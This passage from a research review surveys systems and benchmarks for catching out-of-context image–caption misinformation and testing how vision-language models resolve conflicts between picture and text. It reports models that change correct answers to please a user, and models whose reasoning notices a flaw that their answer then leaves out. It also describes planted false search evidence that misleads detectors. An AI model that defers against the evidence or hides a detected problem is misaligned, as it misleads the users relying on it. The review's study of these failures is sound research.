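Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz, in *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking* (2022), automated both searches. Their system sends the picture to Google's reverse image search, which returns names associated with it and up to 20 results. A crawler opens each page and copies the title and the caption beside the picture. A search on the post's caption returns up to ten other pictures. The system compares the post's caption with the text it found, and the post's picture with the other pictures. It also compares the post's picture and caption directly, using a version of CLIP trained for that task.

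Many search results are irrelevant, so the system learns how much weight to give each one. It computes a score s for how well a result matches the post, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of result j = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Three results with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the best match has the most influence but the other two still count.

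The system was 84.7% accurate on NewsCLIPpings, compared with 66.1% for CLIP without evidence. A simpler system that averaged over all the results reached 70.6%. An early version scored 73.5% with both searches, 62.5% without the pictures from the caption search, and 57.4% without the text from the pages that carried the picture.

Evidence helped people too. Eight crowd workers who saw the search results judged 100 pairs with an average accuracy of 81.0%, about the same as the system's 80% on those pairs. The workers in Luo and colleagues' earlier study, who had no evidence, averaged 65.6% on a different sample. In another test, workers who saw only the four results of each type that the system had weighted most heavily scored 86.2%, while workers who saw the four it had weighted least scored 77.7%.

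These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since later systems passed 90% on the same dataset, but nearly all later work still uses the two searches.

### From a verdict to the picture's true context

SNIFFER, which Qi, Yan and colleagues published in 2024, uses a vision-language model to explain its verdict in words, so a reader learns what is wrong with a post instead of seeing only a percentage. It takes the picture, the caption and the results of a reverse image search. One component, trained for the task, looks for conflicts between the caption, the picture and the names that the search associates with the picture. Another, a text-only language model, compares the caption with text from the web pages that the search found.

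Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025), in *COVE*, put the steps in a different order. Their system first works out the picture's true context and only then judges the caption:

1. It runs both searches and keeps the captions found beside matching pictures.
2. It compares the picture with text and images from Wikipedia to find people, products and landmarks it may show.
3. A vision-language model describes the whole picture, the people in it and individual objects.
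4. A language model, Llama 3, uses this material to fill in seven items: the picture's source, date, place, people, objects and event, and the reason someone took it. If the evidence gives no answer, it writes "Unknown".
5. If the date or place is missing, Llama 3 writes up to three questions that might help and searches Wikipedia for the answers.
6. A language model compares the caption with the completed list.

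COVE was 87.9% accurate on NewsCLIPpings, or 86.7% when Llama 3 also gave the verdict. On a sample of validation pairs, removing all web results lowered its accuracy from 88.3% to about 77%.

Tonglet and colleagues also tested on 5Pils-OOC, which contains 624 images from real fact checks, mostly set in East Africa and South Asia. Each image has the false caption that fact-checkers debunked and a true caption that GPT-4 wrote from their findings. The table gives the results with Llama 3.

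| System | NewsCLIPpings | 5Pils-OOC | True captions accepted (5Pils-OOC) | False captions caught (5Pils-OOC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% | 86.4% | 26.1% |
| COVE | 86.7% | 58.2% | 33.0% | 83.3% |
| COVE, given the true context | 95.1% | 95.9% | 99.7% | 92.1% |

On real fact checks, neither SNIFFER nor COVE did much better than chance. SNIFFER accepted most false captions, while COVE rejected two thirds of the true ones.

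The last row indicates that comparing a caption with the facts was much easier for COVE than finding the facts. When the researchers gave it the correct date, place and other details, it judged nearly every caption correctly. The true captions were easy in this test because GPT-4 had written them from the same details, but the false captions came from real posts, and COVE still caught 92.1% of them.

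COVE did especially poorly on dates. It scored 7.0 on 5Pils-OOC, on a scale where 100 means every date is right. This is partly because the researchers, to keep the comparison fair, gave every system only the titles of the web pages for this test and left out publication dates. For the Murmansk photograph, that would remove the most useful piece of evidence.

A completed list of facts about a picture can also help people spot the next false caption. Tonglet and colleagues gave six students 30 pictures, each with a false caption that a system had already detected, and asked them to judge three new captions for each picture. Three students then saw SNIFFER's explanation of the old caption, and their majority verdicts improved from 38.9% to 60.0% correct. The other three saw COVE's list and improved from 34.4% to 85.6%. SNIFFER's explanation may cover only an error about the place, which doesn't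 help if the new caption gives a wrong date.

### When the search finds the answer key

Some of the high scores on NewsCLIPpings come from *evidence leakage*, where a search returns material that reveals a test item's label, such as the original article with the same picture and caption.

COVE deliberately uses such matches. It labels a pair true if the post's caption is identical to one found with the picture, and out of context if the caption appears online with a clearly different picture. These rules are sensible for a working fact-checker, but on this dataset they partly reconstruct how the designers made the pairs. The rules alone caught more than a third of the mismatched pairs in the validation sample, before the system had worked out any context. Without them, COVE's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 84.2%.

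Abdelnabi and colleagues had already tried to remove this advantage by deleting, for true pairs, any result that matched the post's picture or caption and came from the same website. After retraining, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 80.3%. The final 84.7% comes from an improved system that still uses the filter. But the filter doesn't remove copies on other websites, and many outlets print the same agency photograph with nearly the same caption.

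Tests built from fact checks have a different leak, because the search may return the fact check itself. A search for the Murmansk photograph today could find the articles by *FACT CHECK*, *False* and Logically Facts, and a system would only need to repeat their conclusion. In the first hours after the post appeared, the system would have had to work from the pages published in 2020.

Researchers usually handle this by blocking websites. *XFACTA* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2025) excludes results from every domain used to build its dataset, and some later studies block fact-checking sites altogether. Some debunkings can still get through, because ordinary news sites also report on them. Blocking also makes the test less like normal use, because a platform should use a fact check if one exists. A score with fact checks allowed shows how well a system recognises known falsehoods, while a score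 without them is a better guide to how it would handle a new one.

### Is the problem finding evidence or using it?

Xiao and colleagues built XFacta to find out whether detectors fail because they lack evidence or because they reason badly about it. The dataset has 2,400 posts from X, dated January 2024 to April 2025. Half are real posts from CNN, Fox News, The Guardian and the BBC, and half are fakes that BBC journalists or Community Notes had flagged. The study's main model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, had training data only up to October 2023, so it couldn't have memorised these posts, though newer models may well have been trained on them.

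The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on 240 of the posts with different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | All posts | Real posts | Fake posts | Out-of-context images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 50.8% | 90.8% | 93.8% |
| Text found with the caption | 87.1% | 97.5% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| Pictures found with the caption | 81.7% | 75.8% | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| Text found with the picture | 77.9% | 70.0% | 85.8% | 83.3% |
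| Text found with the model's own questions | 77.5% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 60.4% |

Searching with the caption helped most overall, but it made GPT-4o worse at catching out-of-context images. This is the Kursk problem again, in which the search confirms the event in the caption and the model then accepts the picture. The drop from 93.8% to 77.1% fits this explanation, but the percentages imply a group of 48, so it amounts to only eight posts.

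The figures for real posts should also be read with care, because those posts come from four of the best-known news organisations in English. Other outlets usually cover the same stories, so a caption search can nearly always confirm them. The search might find no such support for an honest post about a local event.

GPT-4o's high score on out-of-context images without evidence also overstates its ability, because the model called about half of the real posts fake too. Its average confidence on the out-of-context images rose from 77 out of 100 without evidence to 85 with text from a reverse image search. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the search gave the model real grounds for its verdicts, although a model's stated confidence is weak evidence of that.

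They then supplied text from both searches and compared four ways of prompting the model to reason. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged only from 88.3% to 91.3%, a difference of about seven posts. For this model, finding evidence mattered far more than the reasoning method, which is consistent with COVE's rise from 58.2% to 95.9% when it had the true context.

Better searches can't help weaker models that are unable to use the evidence. Adding text from a caption search slightly lowered the accuracy of Qwen-VL-7B, a much smaller model, from 60.8% to 59.7%. The choice of reasoning method made a larger difference, with accuracy ranging from 54.8% to 67.1%.

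### When the search finds too little

Sometimes the search finds no earlier copy. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' study, workers found 12.3% of the pairs hard to verify even with the search results, and in some of these the reverse image search hadn't found the picture. On 5Pils-OOC, 36.9% of COVE's errors came from missing facts, most often a date, place or event. Finding no earlier copy isn't suspicious in itself, since a witness's photograph of a breaking event won't have one.

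A search can also return plenty of relevant material that doesn't settle the claim. *SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of an aerial photograph of a flood captioned "This photo shows the 2025 flood in City A." A news report that City A flooded in 2025 is relevant, but it doesn't show that the photograph is of that flood. The photograph's source record settles the claim because it places the scene in Mabi, Japan, in July 2018.

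Ni's system therefore answers two questions separately: whether the post is misleading, and whether the evidence is sufficient to decide. It breaks the post into small claims and estimates whether each piece of evidence supports, refutes or is irrelevant to each claim. From this it computes a probability p that the post is misleading and a probability s that the evidence is sufficient. It gives a verdict only if

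s ≥ 0.52 and H(p) ≤ 0.38

where H(p) is the uncertainty in bits. The limit of 0.38 bits means that the system must be at least about 93% sure of its verdict. Otherwise it abstains, and a person could take over.

To test this, Ni took 600 posts and damaged their evidence in various ways. The table shows the systems' accuracy when they had to answer every time. E2LVLM is a 2025 detector that reorganises the search results before a vision-language model judges the post.

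| Evidence | SAFE-MR | E2LVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 84.6% | 81.2% |
| 75% of the key evidence removed | 75.6% | 68.1% |
| Misleading but related pages added | 78.5% | 71.3% |
| Unresolved conflict between sources | 76.4% | 70.7% |
| No evidence | 64.3% | 62.7% |

SAFE-MR's advantage almost disappeared when neither system had evidence, as one would expect if it comes from using the evidence better.

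Abstaining reduced errors considerably. Across all the conditions, SAFE-MR was wrong about 22% of the time when it answered everything, but 8.5% of the time when it answered only the 80% of cases it ranked as safest. Declining cases by ordinary confidence gave an error rate of 13.8%. Oddly, SAFE-MR's figures imply that it would have been wrong on about three quarters of the cases it declined, so reversing its verdicts on those cases would have been more accurate than keeping them. Damaged evidence might mislead a model that consistently, but the result deserves a closer look.

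People also find it hard to judge whether evidence is sufficient. GPT-5.6-Sol proposed the labels for SAFE-MR's training evidence, and human annotators reviewed them. When a second annotator checked 600 cases, the two annotators agreed on only 82% of them.

### When many pages repeat one source

Ten pages that agree on where a picture came from are better evidence than one only if they didn't all rely on the same source. Suppose there are two possible accounts, equally likely at first, and each page gives the right one four times out of five. The odds that a single page's account is true are then 4 to 1. If ten pages reached the same account independently, the odds would be 4¹⁰ to 1, about a million to one, but if nine of them copied the tenth, the odds would still be 4 to 1.

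When a reused photograph goes viral with a false caption, that caption soon appears on more pages than the original one. A search in May 2022 might have returned dozens of posts that placed the photograph in Kursk and a single Russian page from 2020. The older page should be trusted over the posts because its date rules out their claims, but a program that counts matching pages would choose Kursk.

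Ni's system groups near-identical and syndicated reports and treats each group as one source. It also considers whether a page's origin is known and whether its dates fit the claim. Removing these features together lowered the system's F1 score from 78.5 to 74.2 when the evidence was damaged, but the test doesn't show how much the grouping alone contributes.

### When AI-made copies break the search

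Reverse image search depends on finding a nearly identical picture. An image generator can produce a new version of a news photograph that shows a similar scene but matches nothing online. In *Drifting Away from Truth* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues made such variants of pictures from the NewsCLIPpings dataset, kept the captions, and ran the searches again.

| System | Original pictures | AI-made variants | Variants, with planted false evidence |
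|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3% | 64.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3% | 72.4% | 66.7% |
| SNIFFER | 84.3% | 73.5% | 70.3% |

With the variants, searches returned less relevant pages and the models misread the pictures. For example, given the original photograph of Prince Harry in Afghanistan, GPT-4o-mini used the search results to connect it to the caption about a 27-year-old known for partying. Given the variant, it identified only a soldier in a helicopter and called the post misinformation. Most of its new errors were true posts that it called misinformation. It accepted 75.6% of the true pairs with their original pictures, but only 35.7% with the variants.

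Some of these "errors" are open to dispute. Li and colleagues count a true caption paired with an AI-made variant of the image as real news, and their human reviewers agreed that nearly all the variants kept the original meaning. But a newspaper that printed a generated picture of Prince Harry as a photograph would mislead its readers. A detector that rejects the pair may be right for reasons the benchmark doesn't account for.

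The results are easier to interpret when the researchers planted false text in the search results, as someone might by flooding the web with invented articles. GPT-4o-mini then did worse than guessing. SNIFFER lost only about three more points, so the damage depends a good deal on how a system uses the text it finds.

### Agents that choose their own checks

The systems described so far follow much the same steps for every post. In 2026 researchers focused on *agents*, which use a model to decide which checks to run and when to stop. Two of them used MMFakeBench, a test with four classes: real posts, false text, false pictures and mismatched pairs.

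*Agentic Mixed-Source Multi-Modal Misinformation Detection with Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentM3D, a system that runs up to three checks in order and stops at the first fault it finds. One agent checks the text against retrieved evidence, a second examines the picture, and a third checks whether the text and picture match.

For posts that look difficult, each agent makes five attempts. A scoring model rates the attempts, critics add scores for the text and picture checks, and the system keeps the best attempt. With the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, the system reached 62.0% accuracy on the four classes, compared with 46.9% for a single direct answer. An older cascade without repeated attempts reached 59.4% with the same model, so most of the gain came from splitting the task into stages.

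The extra attempts require more computation, as do the scoring model and the critics. AgentM3D classified 69.1% of the posts as difficult enough to need extra attempts, which works out to an average of about 3.8 attempts per stage. A cascade also makes genuine posts more likely to be flagged as fake, because they must pass every stage. If each check correctly passes 90% of them, only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% pass all three.

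*MM-VeriAgent*, by Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), lets the model learn which tools to use. It has nine, including web search, Wikipedia search, detectors of edited and generated images, and a program that describes pictures. Training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned the higher rewards. The reward for an attempt is

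R = 0.3 V + 2 C + 2 C × E + 0.3 F

V is 1 if the model correctly predicts whether the post is fake, C is 1 if it picks the right class, and F is 1 if its answer has the right format. E ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the evidence the model cites overlaps with a reference list.

The model makes four attempts at each post, and training favours those that score above the average of the four. When a post's image and caption are mismatched, an attempt that identifies the mismatch and cites exactly the right evidence scores 0.3 + 2 + 2 + 0.3 = 4.6. An attempt that calls the post fake but wrongly says the picture was edited scores 0.6.

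Before training, using tools lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the four classes from 34.3% to 26.0%. Training it to imitate 8,000 examples raised the score to 59.6%, and reinforcement learning on 2,000 more posts raised it to 70.4%. Using those 2,000 posts as further examples to imitate gave only 59.8%, so the last gain came from reinforcement learning, not the extra data.

This brought a small model close to GPT-5.5, which scored 71.8% without tools, but required eight specialised processors. Before training, *MM-VeriAgent* had a larger model process every training post five times with the tools and stored the results. Reusing them during training cut the time per post from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds. Once trained, the agent makes at most three tool calls per post.

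The two agents' scores aren't directly comparable, because MM-VeriAgent trained on 10,000 posts from MMFakeBench and AgentM3D trained on none. MM-VeriAgent also has no reverse image search, which matters more for the Murmansk bridge. Its only tool for comparing picture and text writes a description of the picture, and AgentM3D's matching stage also works from a description. A description such as "a collapsed railway bridge in a river" fits the false caption.

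### Checking what the picture shows, whoever made it

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *EVISCENE* that knowing whether AI made a picture doesn't settle whether the picture is factual. A generated image can accurately depict a documented event, and a genuine photograph can appear in a false context. Their agent, EviScene, receives a picture without a caption and decides whether outside evidence supports or refutes the situation it shows.

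EviScene can zoom in on details, read text in the picture, search the web, run a reverse image search, open pages and compare the picture with others it finds. It has no access to fact-checking websites. After each step, it decides what to check next, for up to 24 steps. For example, if a search suggests that the picture shows a museum's opening, the agent can return to the picture and check whether the building was still under construction.

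Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,527 pictures, some generated for the purpose and some collected from the web. They report balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on supported and refuted pictures) and how often a system gave both the right verdict and sufficient grounds for it.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, picture alone | Balanced accuracy, as EviScene | Right verdict with sufficient grounds, as EviScene |
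|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 65.7% | 72.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | not reported | 79.1% | 52.3% |

Searching improved GPT-5.5's verdicts by only about two points, but without a search it gave sufficient grounds for a correct verdict in just 3.7% of cases. The trained Qwen model gave the right verdict on about 78.5% of the pictures and supported it with sufficient grounds on 52.3%, so about a third of its correct verdicts lacked sufficient grounds. The 52.3% fell to 35.9% without web search and to 40.0% without image searches. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded all the answers and had also helped to train the Qwen model, so the grading may have slightly favoured that model.

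EviScene wouldn't solve the bridge case by itself. Given only the Murmansk photograph, without the caption that wrongly dates the collapse to 2022, it should output "supported", because the bridge did collapse. But a good investigation would also find the date and place, which another model could compare with the caption, as COVE does.

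## How vision-language models handle a conflict between picture and text

After a search finds that the Murmansk photograph dates from 2020, a model still has to compare that date with the caption and tell the user that the two conflict. Researchers have mostly tested this skill on contradictions that a model can see without outside evidence.

### Six steps from picture to warning

Suppose a user shows a model the photograph of the wrecked bridge with the caption "The bridge near Murmansk is still standing", and asks whether trains can cross it. A good answer takes six steps:

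1. Read the picture: a railway bridge lies in a river.
2. Read the claim: the bridge is standing.
3. Find the point they share: both concern the state of the bridge.
4. Notice the conflict: a bridge can't be standing and lying in a river.
5. Decide which source to trust: here the picture, unless someone has rebuilt the bridge since.
6. Report it: tell the user that the caption doesn't fit the picture.

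A wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. If a model answers that trains can cross, it may have misread the picture, or it may have recognised the wreck but still based its answer on the caption. Experiments can separate these cases by holding some of the steps fixed.

### One wrong word in a caption

In *CLASH*, Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko (2025) tested vision-language models on very simple conflicts between picture and caption. They took captioned photographs of everyday scenes and had a language model change one object or attribute in each caption, such as "snowboarder" to "skier" or "orange" to "blue". The tested model received the picture, the false caption and a question about the changed detail. It chose from four answers: one that fits the picture, one that fits the caption, a plausible wrong answer, and the correct answer, "Conflicting information – cannot answer". People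 checked all 1,289 test items.

| Model | Reported the conflict | Gave the picture's answer | Gave the caption's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 63.9% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| InternVL 1.5 | 16.7% | 25.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.1% | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.6% | 69.6% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.5% | 75.0% | 15.6% |
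| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.8% | 81.5% | 12.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.1% | 32.3% | 44.7% |

GPT-4.1 mini answered from the picture about 70% of the time, so it could evidently read most of the pictures. It may have missed the conflict with the text, or it may have detected the conflict and followed the picture without mentioning it. The test can't distinguish these two failures.

Every model had instructions to choose the conflict option if the image and the description contradicted each other. The high scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore show that they can find a simple conflict when told there might be one, but not that they would point one out unasked.

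A model can also score well by reporting conflicts too readily. InstructBLIP, the best open model, answered only 42.7% of questions correctly when the caption was true, while InternVL 1.5 answered 92.5% correctly. Popordanoska and colleagues ran this check only on open models, so it doesn't show how often GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly reports a conflict.

Even the best models caught some kinds of conflict less often than others. GPT-5 caught 97.3% of the conflicts about animals but 75.7% of those about numbers. It caught 68.2% of the conflicts in a separate set of 271 captions that misstated a position, such as by saying "left" instead of "right".

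Before training, LLaVA-1.5-7B caught none of the conflicts when it answered in its own words. After training on about 15,000 similar examples, it caught 76.9%, and its accuracy on true captions hardly changed (92.8% before, 91.2% after). When trained on twice as many examples without quality checks, it caught only 51.8% of the conflicts. The same language model wrote the false captions for training and testing, so some of the gain could come from recognising that model's style.

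### Conflicts that need several clues

In *CrossCheck-Bench*, Tian, Si and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the early steps from the later ones. Their 14,690 questions are about online product listings with inserted contradictions. A typical warning sign is a luxury logo beside a suspiciously low price.

Level 1 questions mostly test one skill used to read the picture or the claim, such as recognising a brand. Level 2 questions combine two or three skills, for example to compare a product's attributes across picture and text. In Level 3 questions, the model must combine several clues with a rule or general knowledge to find a contradiction. The table shows the average of the task scores at each level.

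| | Level 1: perception | Level 2: integration | Level 3: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 79% | 73% |
| Seed 1.6 | 70% | 83% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 85% | 70% |
| InternVL3-78B | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74% | 82% | 64% |
| InternVL3-38B | 67% | 75% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69% | 79% | 63% |
| Ovis2-34B | 68% | 78% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 68% | 74% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59% | 66% | 59% |
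| Ovis2-16B | 69% | 77% | 57% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 68% | 73% | 56% |
| Ovis2-8B | 62% | 67% | 54% |
| Average of the 13 models | 69% | 77% | 63% |
| Seven human experts | 93% | 95% | 88% |

Tian and colleagues describe a steady decline from perception to reasoning, but the level averages don't show one. Models did best at level 2. They trailed people by about 24 points at level 1 and 25 at level 3, so relative to people they were about as weak at perception as at reasoning. (The paper gives the overall human average as 95.2%, although its 15 task scores average 91.9%.)

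Comparing two related tasks gives better evidence that reasoning adds difficulty. The models averaged 89.6% on a task that requires locating an object, recognising it and reading nearby text, but 59.0% on one that also requires comparing attributes across several images and applying a rule. People's scores fell less, from 99.5% to 88.0%.

None of the remedies in this study helped much. Applying rules was the hardest of the three skills that Tian and colleagues tried to improve, and the model started at 49.1%. Training on 500 selected questions raised this score to 49.5%, and asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 50.8%. They got the best score, 53.5%, by having the model write an answer with reasons, then drawing boxes around the objects it had mentioned and asking again. These gains are much smaller than LLaVA's in CLASH, but Tian and colleagues trained on only 500 examples,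 and the CLASH task is much narrower.

### Persuasive text against a clear picture

In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called ConText-VQA to study whether models trust a picture or text that contradicts it. They began with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all 11 of their models answered correctly, because the study needed questions on which the models read the picture correctly. For each question, they picked a tempting wrong answer and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages arguing for it.

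One question is about the position of the highest bird in a picture. The bird is in flight, but a message might contain a flat assertion that it is sitting. Other messages might back this up with a supposed lack of motion blur, a claim of expertise in image processing, or an emotional description of the bird's calm. After a single message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.7%.

| Model | Plain insistence | Seemingly logical argument | Average of all four styles |
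|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3% | 90.7% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.4% | 79.6% | 69.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 75.6% | 45.4% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8% | 42.6% | 64.4% |
| InternVL3-2B | 71.5% | 44.9% | 61.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 75.0% | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 31.6% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| InternVL3-1B | 38.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 20.8% | 19.2% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3% | 10.5% | 27.4% |
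| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.3% |

GPT-4o kept its answer against most arguments about the picture but usually changed it when the user asserted a different answer without an argument. That looks more like deference than persuasion. The messages came from the user and began with phrases such as "Actually, the truth is", so a model trained to be agreeable may have taken them as a sign of which answer the user wanted. The experiment therefore does not separate trust in text from reluctance to contradict a person. The models also had to pick one of the original answers, so they could not report a conflict.

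Starting with correct answers is a good but imperfect control for perception. The *Mirage* experiments showed that leading models can answer many visual questions without any image, so some of the 920 correct answers may not have come from the picture.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a warning that told the four closed models to examine the image carefully and make sure their answers matched it. The warning raised average accuracy by 4.4 to 8.6 points, but GPT-4o mini still got only 22.9% right.

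### Text that hurts one model and helps another

In September 2026, Lai and Huang's *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* tested whether a sentence beside the picture, presented as background information, has a similar effect. Sycophancy usually means agreeing with a user against the facts, but the paper extends the term to *contextual sycophancy*, in which a model follows accompanying text against the picture.

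Researchers used 499 AI-generated pictures of scenes that defy common sense. For each picture, another model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote a false sentence describing what one would normally expect to see. The researchers then compared several ways of asking about the picture.

| Model | Picture only | Picture and false text | Step-by-step reasoning | Stronger order to trust the picture | Describe the picture first, read the text later |
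|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 48.1% | 50.5% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 46.2% | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 55.1% | 62.3% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 65.1% | 71.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 55.5% | 76.0% | 68.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 39.5% | 68.3% | 58.8% |

GPT-5.1 did much worse with the picture and false text than with the picture alone, but the other five models did better. The text may have helped them identify the detail in question. The prompt with the text also included an instruction to prioritize the picture, which may explain part of the gain.

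GPT-5.1's score of 7.9% is also fragile. It scored 68.0% on 100 of the pictures when GPT-4o rewrote their false sentences. With the original generator, even true sentences lowered its score on the full set, from 26.3% to 17.8%. A true sentence agrees with the picture, so conflict can't explain that drop. However, the researchers did not have people check the true sentences, so some may have been inaccurate.

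The method in the last column uses two calls. In the first, the model describes the picture without seeing the text. In the second, it receives the description, the text and the question, with instructions to prefer the description if it was confident in it. GPT-5.1 scored 63.7% when the first call also included the text, and hiding the text added another 20.5 points. For Kimi K2.5, hiding the text lowered the score.

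Much of the method's success may come from its instructions, which largely determine in advance which source the model should rely on. This works here because the picture is always correct, but it would work less well for a blurred photograph with an accurate caption.

### A false sentence in the model's own reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to check a claim against the picture. In *Seeing Is Not Checking* (November 2026), Lyu, Shi and Wang tested whether ten open models do so. They inserted one false sentence at the start of a model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. In one example, the picture shows a black cap, the inserted sentence calls it red, and Kimi-VL answers "red".

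The 3,000 questions cover everyday scenes, charts and pages of mathematics. For each model, the researchers counted only questions that it answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one. This controls for perception more strictly than ConText-VQA does, because it also shows that an inserted sentence doesn't in itself confuse the model. A neutral sentence about examining the image carefully left accuracy on everyday scenes at about 94%.

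With the false sentence, the models still gave the right answer on only 49.8% of everyday scenes and gave the false one on 46.0%. Accuracy ranged from 16.2% for ERNIE 4.5 to 84.0% for Gemma 4 26B. The other models were Qwen3-VL-30B, Qwen3.5 in two sizes, Qwen3.6-35B, GLM-4.1V, MiMo-VL, InternVL3.5 and Kimi-VL.

Lyu and colleagues then replaced each picture with text stating the same fact and kept the false sentence. The table shows how often the models recovered on questions they could answer from either source.

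| Material | Evidence in the picture | Evidence in text |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 50% | 86% |
| Charts | 69% | 79% |
| Mathematics | 78% | 87% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved from 40% to 95% on everyday scenes. Only one of the ten models, Qwen3.6-35B, did worse on them with text.

The models could read the pictures, since they answered correctly without the false sentence. They could also overrule a sentence in their own reasoning, since they usually did so when the evidence was text. But they often failed to use the picture to check a written claim, a task that corresponds to finding the shared point and noticing the conflict.

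The comparison isn't perfectly even, though. When the text says the cap is black, the model only has to compare "black" with "red", but with the picture it must first turn what it sees into something it can compare with a word. The experiment can't show whether the models failed at this step or completed it and then missed the conflict.

The models were still processing the image. Lyu and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. The two models they examined for this gave the relevant object more attention than the rest of the picture, even when they went on to repeat the false claim. Doubling the weight on the image changed recovery by less than five points.

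Adding the sentence "Let me check this condition against the image" raised recovery on everyday scenes by 2 to 15 points. But it led some models to reject true statements, especially about charts and mathematics.

Training InternVL3.5-8B on examples of a model checking and correcting a false statement worked better. Recovery across the three kinds of material rose from 61.1% to 88.4%. Training on the same questions with true statements gave only 69.6%, so most of the gain came from the correction examples. The improvement carried over to false sentences that began "Looking at the image", a wording absent from the training examples.

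### Noticing a conflict without reporting it

A model can complete the first five steps and still not tell the user about the problem. In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,146 questions with a deliberate flaw, such as a contradiction between text and picture or a missing image. The prompts gave no hint of the flaws. When a question about the anatomy of the skull came with a geometric diagram, GPT-5.2 answered without mentioning the mismatch.

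The researchers could compare the reasoning with the final answer for five models. On average, the reasoning identified the flaw in 47% of cases, but the answer mentioned it in only 28%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left out 28% of the flaws it had found, and Doubao Seed 1.6 left out 68%. These figures cover all types of flaw, and only 284 of the questions involve contradictions between text and picture.

Gemini 3 Pro pointed out the contradiction in 70.1% of those 284 cases and Qwen3-VL-235B in 66.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 21.8%, GPT-5.2 in 16.2% and GPT-5.1 in 10.6%. A model got no credit if it silently corrected the mistake, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean it missed the conflict. The low scores do suggest that GPT-5's 86.8% in CLASH depended partly on having a conflict option to choose, although the questions in MMPCBench are also harder.

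Reporting more conflicts can bring more false alarms. On 639 questions with no flaw, Qwen3-VL-235B wrongly reported one in 18.8% of cases, compared with 1.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. On a platform where nearly all posts are honest, a false-alarm rate of 18.8% would make the warnings almost useless.

### Which explanation fits the results?

Weak perception explains part of the problem. In *Moground*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) paired pictures with captions that were irrelevant to the question but didn't contradict the picture. In seven open models, the added caption turned 3.4% to 13.6% of correct answers into wrong ones. Models that read the pictures better were less easily distracted, and reducing a picture's resolution made the same model easier to distract. A model may answer correctly but with so little confidence that any extra text can change its answer. Low confidence can't be the whole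 explanation, though, because Lyu and colleagues' models recovered on only 47.5% of everyday scenes where they had given the right answer a probability above 99%.

A general preference for text fits the results less well. In CLASH, several of the models that missed conflicts mostly answered from the picture. Zhou and colleagues also tested distraction in both directions on a harder set of questions. Two of the seven models lost more correct answers when given irrelevant text, four lost more when given irrelevant pictures, and one showed no clear difference. Models tended to be more easily distracted when the answer was in the medium they handled less well. Since many models handle text better than pictures, this can easily look like a preference for text.

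Training mostly on matching pictures and captions may also leave models with little practice in checking one against the other. Models improved after training on conflicting pairs in CLASH and in Lyu and colleagues' study, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because extra practice can fix a weakness whatever caused it. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models from the start, one with conflicting pairs and one without.

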